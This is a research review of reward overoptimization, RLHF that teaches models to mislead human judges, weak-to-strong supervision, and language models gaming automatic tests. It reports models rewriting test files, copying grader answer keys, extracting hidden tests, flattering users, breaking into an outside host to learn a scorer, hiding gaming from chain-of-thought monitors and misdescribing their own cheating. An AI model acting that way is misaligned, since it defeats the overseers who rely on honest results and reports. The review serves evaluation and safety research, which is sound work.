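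The decline also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

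A reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences is itself a proxy, and apparently a poor one, so developers who test several reward models and keep the most accurate may still end up with a bad one. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training a language model with a leading reward model from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The language model improved on three tests of following instructions and got notably worse on two others. Accuracy on typical pairs of answers is weak evidence of how well a reward model will score the unusual answers that optimisation will find.

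### When the judges are people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the second approximation with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

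The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, and the programmers had ten minutes to judge a program. For each task, the researchers compared verdicts on the model's answers to 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning, without telling the evaluators which version of the model had produced each answer.

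Training on the reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of users on a public website that compares chatbots. Training on the programming task rewarded passing the two easiest tests. Results on these tests agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

| Training | Rise in answers judged correct | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
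|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so nearly all of the apparent progress was false. After training, the evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs, so they had not become lazier.

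The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. In the reading task, models invented quotations both before and after training, but the later ones were relevant and included convincing statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

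#### A dispute about the set-up

This experiment looks much weaker as evidence about ordinary training after a critique published two years later. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model received only about the first 482 tokens. When the critics had OpenAI's GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the questions.

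The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. Without fixes, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a newer language model that could reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell.

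According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the missing passages as realistic because human judges often can't read everything either. That is true of many judges, but the paper had not mentioned it, and it doesn't explain why the language model couldn't read the passage. The critics did not repeat the human study, the specialised reward model or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may be why the programs became so dense.

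The human verdicts are still valid measurements of those models. They show what happened when the reward carried almost no information about correctness, which is also the situation above a judge's ceiling. Selection then acted on whatever else affected the reward, here the plausibility of an argument. But a system above the ceiling could find the right answer, whereas these models had seen only a tenth of the story and mostly had to guess.

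#### Flattery and vagueness

Other work from 2025 and 2026 had similar results to the original experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers looked for: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and paltering by 4.1%.

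Judges also tend to like agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that optimising for their preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a preference for agreement in the data biases the reward and then the model's behaviour. The Price equation suggests the same mechanism, since flattery spreads whenever it covaries with reward, even if judges never knowingly choose it.

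Chandna and colleagues accept that models have learned to mislead people in commercial products. They attribute this to training on users' feedback, which differs from the judgements of paid annotators. An annotator with instructions and time to check facts should be able to assess harder answers than a user who presses a button after reading the first paragraph. But neither can reward a correct answer that looks wrong to them.

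### Students that outperform their supervisors

People may still be able to train a system that is better than they are, if the system learns more from their judgements than the judgements contain. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested an analogy to this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on labels from a weak one, then checked its answers against the true labels. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

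(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels gets 75%, and the same model trained on true labels gets 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

Student models usually did better than the models that supervised them. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. It recovered nearly 80% when training included an extra term that favoured its own confident answers. Results were much worse when the task was predicting which answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

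Whether a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on how predictable the errors are. Suppose a supervisor gets 20% of true-or-false questions wrong. If the errors are random, the student can't predict them, so the true answer remains its best guess at what the supervisor will say. With enough examples, the student could get almost everything right. Now suppose the supervisor instead misjudges every question that contains a double negative, and these make up 20% of the total. The student can learn that rule as easily as any other, and it then agrees with its supervisor every time and gets only 80% of the questions right.

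The length of training matters because some of the supervisor's errors are harder to learn to predict. A student may first learn the general pattern in the labels and only later learn these errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore warns against excessive training on weak labels. It finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective.

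The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. A simpler version for squared errors shows why. Suppose the student can express only a limited range of rules, the truth is one of them, and any mixture of two rules in the range is also in it. The student picks the rule closest to the teacher's labels. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth. So if the teacher is 5 from the truth and 4 from the student, the student is at most 3 from the truth.

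The student improves on the teacher here because it can't express the teacher's mistakes, but a very capable model can express almost anything, including a good description of its judges' mistakes. Human errors may also be easier to learn than GPT-2's, because language models are first trained to predict what people write. So the encouraging results may not carry over to systems that can predict their human judges' errors well.

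### How fast oversight fails as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It gives both players Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above its opponent has an expected score of about 91%. Each player's rating at a particular game depends on its general ability only within a range, below which the player is incompetent at the game and above which further ability makes no difference.

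The researchers studied chains of supervision, in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated how often oversight succeeds:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about hidden weaknesses in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success is even less likely when the supervised system is stronger. Debate does far better than the other three games, which suggests that the form of supervision matters at least as much as the size of the capability gap. Still, an overseer that fails almost half the time is not reliable enough to justify trusting a system whose mistakes are dangerous. The figures come from a model fitted to games between AI systems, so they are more useful for comparing the games than for predicting how well human supervisors would do.

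### Predicting a judge and optimising against one

The hopeful reading of this evidence is that a strong model already has most of the ability people want, and their judgements only need to show it which task to do. Random errors in the judgements then cancel out, and the model ends up better than its judges. The other reading is that the model learns its judges' preferences, including their mistakes, and further training makes it better at pleasing them.

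A reward model might predict quality better than the people who trained it and still fail when a language model is trained against it. The weak-to-strong experiments measured how well a student labels questions that somebody else chose. In RLHF, a language model writes its own answers, and training favours whichever ones score highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but the reward model ranks it above every good one. Its accuracy hardly suffers, but when it picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, it will pick one of these bad ones about 63% of the time.

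The repaired reading experiment supports the optimistic interpretation for work that judges can still check. Once the reward model could compare an argument with the passage, finding the right answer was a good way to earn reward, and training improved accuracy by 23 points. When a question is too hard for the judge to check, a correct answer earns no more than one that only looks correct. A model may still answer such questions correctly because it learned to do so on easier ones, but the reward no longer corrects it if it stops.

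## Language models that game automatic tests

For work such as mathematics and coding, developers often replace the human judge and the reward model with a checker, a program that runs tests, because flattery has no effect on it. The language model attempts each task many times, and the checker usually gives each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the model more likely to do whatever it did in the attempts that passed. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But a checker verifies only what its author thought to test, and coding agents can sometimes edit the files that contain the tests.

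### Why hard tasks favour gaming

Suppose an attempt that games the test always passes, and an honest attempt passes with probability *s*. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward. The ratio of gamed to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 1/*s* per round. If a model starts with one gamed attempt for every 1,000 honest ones, gaming takes over at very different speeds:

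| Honest success rate | Growth of the ratio per round | Rounds until half of all attempts are gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 times | about 135 |
| 50% | 2 times | about 10 |
| 10% | 10 times | 3 |
| 0% | no limit | 1 |

Real training takes smaller steps and doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the same pressure applies. Honest work earns nearly as much as gaming when a model can do the task, but it earns nothing when the task is beyond the model. Gaming is then the only behaviour that training can reinforce. Developers cannot avoid this by using easy tasks, because if every attempt passes, training has no difference in reward to act on.

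Training can only reinforce gaming that has already occurred. If a model never tries to game the test for a task it can't do, all its attempts score zero and it learns nothing from them. Whether it learns to game tests therefore depends largely on whether it has any tendency to do so before reinforcement learning begins.

### How gaming starts and spreads

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced where that first tendency can come from. Their task is an arithmetic game in which a model combines numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. It earns the proxy reward if the test passes. The researchers also calculated a true reward, which required a correct expression for the original problem, but did not use it in training.

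Developers often start by having a model imitate solutions from a stronger one. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They then followed common practice and kept only the attempts that passed the test. This removed a few hundred failures but left in the attempts that cheated, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599.

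Eight models went through reinforcement learning without seeing these examples. Only two learned to game the test, and the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained the models that had not gamed it to imitate the examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ended up gaming the test on 96% of problems, while its true reward fell. Some models were much less affected, and Llama 3.1-8B still hardly gamed the test. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples in each run, gaming appeared sooner when a larger share of the examples showed cheating.

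The models also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems they had not trained on. A monitoring model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had really solved the problem. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share that cheated rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. In the arithmetic game, the trained models often rewrote the test, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into the program. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The evidence fits this, although the monitor's agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

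*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar result. After OpenAI models were trained on examples of gaming in minor matters, the rate of successful gaming on tasks with serious consequences rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, so the result may overstate how far gaming would spread in ordinary work.

Removing the 1.2% of examples that were bad before training was the most effective remedy in the arithmetic game. Gaming then stayed near zero, and the true reward was the highest of any condition. The researchers also tried a penalty that reduced the reward for a gamed solution from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75. This brought gaming below 20%, and honest performance recovered. But an honest failure earned 0, so gaming still earned more on any problem the model could not solve.

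Both remedies require the testers to recognise a gamed solution. This was easy here because anyone can check the arithmetic and see whether a file has changed. For work that the testers can't assess, they would have to filter the examples with the same test that the gamed solutions pass.

### What the published rates count

Three sets of tests have measured gaming across many models. In the first, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up code. Thaman arranged the files as many public benchmarks do, with tests and other useful information within the agent's reach, and planted no traps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a 50 MB log. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps, while doing the task properly takes about eight. Thaman used fixed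 rules to search each run's log for this and other kinds of gaming. The models' rates of gaming ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, takes a different approach by planting an opportunity to cheat in most of its tasks. In one task, an agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, but the image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. It counts as cheating if the agent tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the pointer. The overall score averages ten categories, nine of which count cheating. The other, flattery, measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion. Scores ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

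Several of these tasks are almost impossible to pass honestly, although the agent cannot know this at the start. The photograph checker uses random coordinates instead of the real location. Another task is to count the pieces in a jigsaw, but its checker accepts only a planted eight-digit number. CheatBench's high rates therefore partly reflect what agents do when honest work keeps failing.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of gaming. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, gaming rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7%.

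Three models appear in both of the later tests:

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 does best in both tests, but the other two models swap ranks. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench, while the later version 6.2 had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. These figures can't show whether the newer version is more honest or Gray Swan's scenarios are less likely to elicit dishonesty from it.

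#### Why the rates cannot be compared

The measured rate of gaming depends on what the testers count. CheatBench counts an attempt to cheat even if it fails. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues count only solutions that pass the visible tests. If a model attempts 100 problems, passes the visible tests on 20 and games 10 of those, the gamed solutions make up 50% of the passing solutions but 10% of all attempts.

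The measured rate also depends on how testers detect gaming. In 2025, METR first looked for gaming in o3's work by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It then examined every run on the same tasks and found far more gaming, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced suspicious scores. On another set of tasks, scores were capped at 1, so a successfully gamed run scored the same as an honest success. For those tasks, METR used a model to read through the work. Both methods raised many false alarms.

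*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect test gaming on programming problems: tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. This is encouraging for those problems, but a judge may be less reliable when the work is harder to understand.

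Small changes in the set-up can matter more than the choice of model. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test in which an agent could secretly consult a chess engine. GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted the engine in 90% of games when the instructions asked it to beat the best chess programs. The rate fell to 15% after they changed one sentence to ask about its ability against "other players". The software that connects a model to its tools also had a large effect. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with Meta's own software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

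Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. On a task in METR's 2025 work, o3 gamed the test 80% of the time with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer intended. On CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 75% to 59%. Some newer models seem to follow this instruction much better. But a model that rarely cheats when told not to may still cheat often when nobody mentions cheating.

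### Difficulty, capability and training

The evidence is clearest that models game tests more often when the tasks are harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, less time and extra checks, but left the opportunities for gaming unchanged. The rate of gaming rose for all 13 models. For o3, it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and two Claude models that had never gamed the standard tasks gamed the harder versions in 1% to 2% of cases. Longer tasks also give an agent more time to come across a shortcut, so difficulty may not explain the whole rise.

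Thaman's experiments with chains of tasks support the same conclusion. Gaming rose sharply once a chain reached the fifth step, the first that the agent could not check for itself. Longer chains also offer more chances to game, but that alone would produce a steadier rise. In *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, GPT-5-mini consistently gamed tests once the task became impossible, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did.

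#### Whether better models game more

Studies disagree on whether more capable models game tests more. On matched CheatBench tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models. They came across fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. The US standards agency NIST cites an experiment on deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Claude models were an exception in that experiment. The review also cites SpecBench, in which more capable models gamed less. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most successful model and had a gaming rate of 0%.

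One reason for the conflict may be that a more capable model is better at finding loopholes but also needs them less often, because it can do more of the tasks honestly. On a fixed set of tasks, either effect could be larger. If developers keep making the tasks harder to match the model, it no longer needs loopholes less often, but it is still better at finding them. For a system whose abilities are near the limit of what its testers can measure, the most important gaming rates are therefore those on tasks it can barely do.

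#### What training contributes

Thaman's best evidence on training compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both come from the same base model, but V3 learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 gamed 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. From the stated number of runs, that is about two cases against 38, out of roughly 275 each. The gap is far too large to be luck, even though V3's own rate is very uncertain. (Thaman's separate V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for each type of task are puzzling, since a single case among about 70 runs would already be 1.4%.)

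Thaman treats this as an association rather than proof that reinforcement learning caused the gaming, because other parts of the training also differed. The paper reports the same pattern at other companies, where models trained mainly to reason by reinforcement learning gamed more, but this evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had reinforcement learning but never gamed the standard tasks, and Thaman counts it among the models that had reinforcement learning as one part of broader training.

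In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran reinforcement learning on simple grid games converted to text. In one game, an agent is meant to sail laps around a track but is rewarded for entering certain squares. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the game, moved back and forth between two squares instead of completing laps. Training smaller models on the visible reward raised that reward, but a hidden score for the intended behaviour did not improve and sometimes fell. The instructions did not state the goal, so some failures may have been misunderstandings. When told to complete laps, one model did much better but still scored less than half as much as another model that had worked out the goal unaided.

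Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen gaming, but six of the eight models in the arithmetic game did not learn gaming from it. The outcome depends on whether the model already games occasionally, whether gaming passes the checker, and how often honest attempts earn the reward.

Better checkers also help. When Thaman moved the graders' files out of reach and tightened the checks, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about as many tasks as before. These changes removed the known loopholes, but Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler ones.

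### Three time horizons for one model

Gaming can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

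METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

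None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts measures how many tasks the model can do honestly. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheated more on the ones it couldn't do, discarding them removes mostly failures and makes the model look better. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which were already scarce.

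METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than others at the time. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

Agents have also gone outside the test to learn how it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Training might favour learning about scorers because it could help with many sets of tasks, while an answer key helps with only one.

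### Selection for gaming that nobody notices

Developers try to detect gaming and remove it. Suppose they have 1,000 candidate models, of which 200 game the test, and a detector that catches 90% of those 200. They discard the 180 it catches. Of the 820 that remain, 20 still game the test, so the rate has fallen from 20% to 2.4%. But all 20 do it in ways the detector misses, so running it again would find nothing.

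If the developers then keep the top 10% of the survivors by score, and gaming the test earns full marks, all 20 will be among the 82 that remain. The rate of gaming is then back up to 24%, and the detector still flags none of them.

This assumes the detector misses the same kinds of gaming every time. If it missed cases at random, running it again would catch about 18 of the 20. A different kind of detector is therefore more useful than a second run of the same one.

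A candidate can game a test without intending to. Ofria's digital organisms got past their check without knowing that it existed, and a Darwin Gödel Machine agent got past a check whose code it could not see.

Developers can accidentally train models to hide that they are gaming a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can search this text for signs of gaming. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of gamed runs where the reasoning was visible, so a monitor that relied on such statements would have missed the other 28%. If developers also penalise a model whenever the monitor objects, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer gaming the test or by no longer mentioning it. Khalifa and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which stronger training led the model to hide its intentions while still gaming at a high rate.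 CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that developers may inadvertently train models to hide evidence of cheating.

#### Models that recognise a test

Gaming would be especially hard to detect if models behaved well only when they recognised a test. Models can recognise some tests. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking and looked for the encrypted answers online. Anthropic found that two attempts to recover the answers succeeded and sixteen failed. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

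Agents that recognise a test do not necessarily behave better. On CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. The difference doesn't show that suspicion makes agents cheat more, because an agent that never finds the planted clue has little reason to be suspicious and less opportunity to cheat. But the figures are evidence against the idea that current models generally behave well whenever they suspect a test, at least when they state the suspicion.

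A model's statements about its own conduct are also unreliable. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein and found where a colleague's designs were stored. It wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in the next step. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber-security tasks and found that all of them cheated. Asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

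### Two explanations for a low rate

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible. OpenAI had detected and reported them, had not trained the model against its written reasoning, and would probably have noticed worse faults too. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI would have needed new techniques to fix such serious problems so quickly, but probably trained both models in similar ways.

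The simpler explanation is that training worked. Claude Opus 5 cheated in an average of 49% of cases across the nine CheatBench categories that count cheating, and Opus 5.5 cheated in about 11%. Such a fast improvement is plausible, since removing 1.2% of the examples prevented gaming in the arithmetic game. CheatBench also records what agents do, not only what they write, so an agent can't hide that it opened a file by leaving this out of its reasoning. Still, Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planned opportunities to cheat.

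The observed rate of gaming is the true rate multiplied by the share of gaming that the detector catches, so it can fall either because a model games less or because the detector misses more. Suppose testers find gaming in 18% of an older model's runs and 1% of a newer one's, and the detector caught 90% of the older model's gaming. The older model's true rate was then 20%. The newer model's true rate is about 1.1% if the detector still catches 90% of gaming, but 20% if it now catches only 5%.

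One way to tell the two explanations apart is to give the model deliberately impossible tasks. It can pass these only by gaming the test, so testers don't need a detector. If the newer model rarely passes, that supports the view that training worked, unless the model recognises such tasks and behaves differently on them.

Testers could also run a second detector that they did not use to train or select the model. If the new model has improved, both detectors should find less gaming, but if it has only learned to avoid the first, the second should find about as much as before. Testers can also use the overlap between the two to estimate the total number of cases. If each finds 10 cases and 8 are the same, there are probably about 12 or 13 in total, but if only one is the same, there may be about 100. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two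 detectors miss cases independently, and it underestimates the total if some kinds of gaming escape both.

Evidence from ordinary use would help too, because users are not trying to test the model. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases. If a model behaves well in tests but not in comparable real work, its low rate of misbehaviour in tests is misleading.

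It also matters how the developer achieved the improvement. Removing bad examples and repairing loopholes take away the reward for gaming, whereas penalising whatever a monitor catches also rewards the model for evading the monitor. Only someone who can examine the developer's training and monitoring can tell which happened. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot show that a model isn't simply getting better at evading the monitors, because showing that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

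## Ways to measure and select beyond the testers' own ability

Testers can catch a model gaming its tests without learning how good its honest work is. If that work is better than they can judge, they can look for a test with a higher ceiling, or keep their current test and optimise less hard against it so that its ceiling does less harm.

Testers can sometimes measure higher ability with the tasks they already have by changing how they score them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) argues that pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse to separate leading agents. It recommends using an objective on which agents can beat the reference solution, and measuring cost separately. For example, testers could score a correct program by how much faster it runs than the task author's. This works only if speed is part of what people want.

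### Rating systems against each other

Testers of chess and Go engines already rank them by their games against each other, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. Most rating lists use Elo ratings, where the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

E_A and E_B are the two ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. This is the same logistic formula used for exam questions, but on a different scale, where each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 1,746 and GPT-5.5 at 1,445. The difference of 301 points gives GPT-5.4 an expected score of 85% against GPT-5.5.

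The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1,000. If they had chosen 5,000, every other rating would have been 4,000 points higher and the predictions would have been the same. So you can't tell from a rating of 1,746 whether a model can design a bridge or find a bug. A large gap in ratings need not mean a large gap in ability either, because a sprinter who is always 0.05 seconds faster than a rival wins every race and would be rated far higher.

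Contests between models also need a judge, which is often a language model when the answers are open-ended. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) finds that such a judge can change its verdict between runs on the same answers, even with a fixed version and the randomness setting at zero. This happened in close cases, which decide the order of similar models. The paper recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing how often its verdicts change. This would expose an inconsistent judge but not a biased one, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never changes its verdict.

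### Tournaments in which models set the questions

In 1535, the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all the problems he was given, and Fior solved none. Several research groups have copied this format by having AI models set problems for each other, so that the questions can get harder as the models improve.

In Henniger and Poesia's duels, each puzzle is a short program that accepts or rejects an answer. A puzzle might ask for positive whole numbers x and y such that x² − 61y² = 1. The smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049, which is hard to guess but which a computer can check instantly. The model that sets a puzzle must also supply a solution, and the opponent scores if that solution is wrong. If it is right, the setter scores when the opponent fails to solve the puzzle, and the round is a draw when the opponent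 succeeds. A tournament of 918 duels between 18 models cost about $2,400.

The duels separated two models that ordinary benchmarks could barely tell apart:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| Valid puzzles solved in the duels | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| Rounds won when setting the puzzle | 60.4% | 38.2% |

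Both models solved nearly every valid puzzle, so the 301-point gap comes almost entirely from setting them. The test had nearly reached its ceiling for solving, and the best models' ratings now depended on how well they set puzzles. The two skills are related, but a setter can also win in an easier way. Almost half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, which scrambles an input in a way that is easy to check and practically impossible to reverse. A setter who chooses the input first may know the answer without being any better at finding it.

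Henniger and Poesia partly checked for this by having models solve their own puzzles again without their notes. For 95% of the valid puzzles, either the setter or the opponent found a solution. The remaining 5% came mostly from the strongest setters, which Henniger and Poesia consider consistent with genuine difficulty. The same pattern would also appear if the strongest setters were the best at hiding a key.

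Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 models set 30 mathematics problems each and try to solve everyone else's. Every solver got 39% of the valid problems right, so those problems did nothing to rank them. But new entrants brought harder ones. Of the problems set by the two newest models, 27.6% defeated at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems from the other entrants. (The paper gives the newcomers' total as 275 problems, which is hard to square with 30 each.)

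No program checks the answers to these problems. When a solver disagreed with the setter, GPT-5.4 decided who was right, although it was also the top-rated solver in the tournament. If GPT-5.4 shares a mistake with the setter, a better model that answers correctly loses the mark, as it would with a wrong answer key. If all the models make the same mistake, no solver disagrees with the setter, so the answer isn't checked.

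Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, object that duels reward private information and hidden keys. In their protocol, SepaRank, one model (the setter) puts a yes-or-no question to several others (the solvers) at once and commits to an answer. Each solver reports the probability that the committed answer is "yes". The setter's reward is the variance of these reports. If three solvers report 0.9 and two report 0.1, the reward is about 0.15. If the question is "Am I thinking of an even number?", sensible solvers all report 0.5, and the reward is zero. Each solver's penalty is the squared difference between its report and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so the penalty for reporting 0.5 is always 0.25 and the penalty for a confident mistake is far larger.

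The protocol needs no judge because the committed answer settles the result. The team's summary, *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, describes ten games of 20 rounds between 11 models. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with the models' average score on existing benchmarks, although the team warns that the confidence intervals are wide because there were few runs. The protocol can't reveal a misconception that all the models share, since a question they all answer the same way scores nothing.

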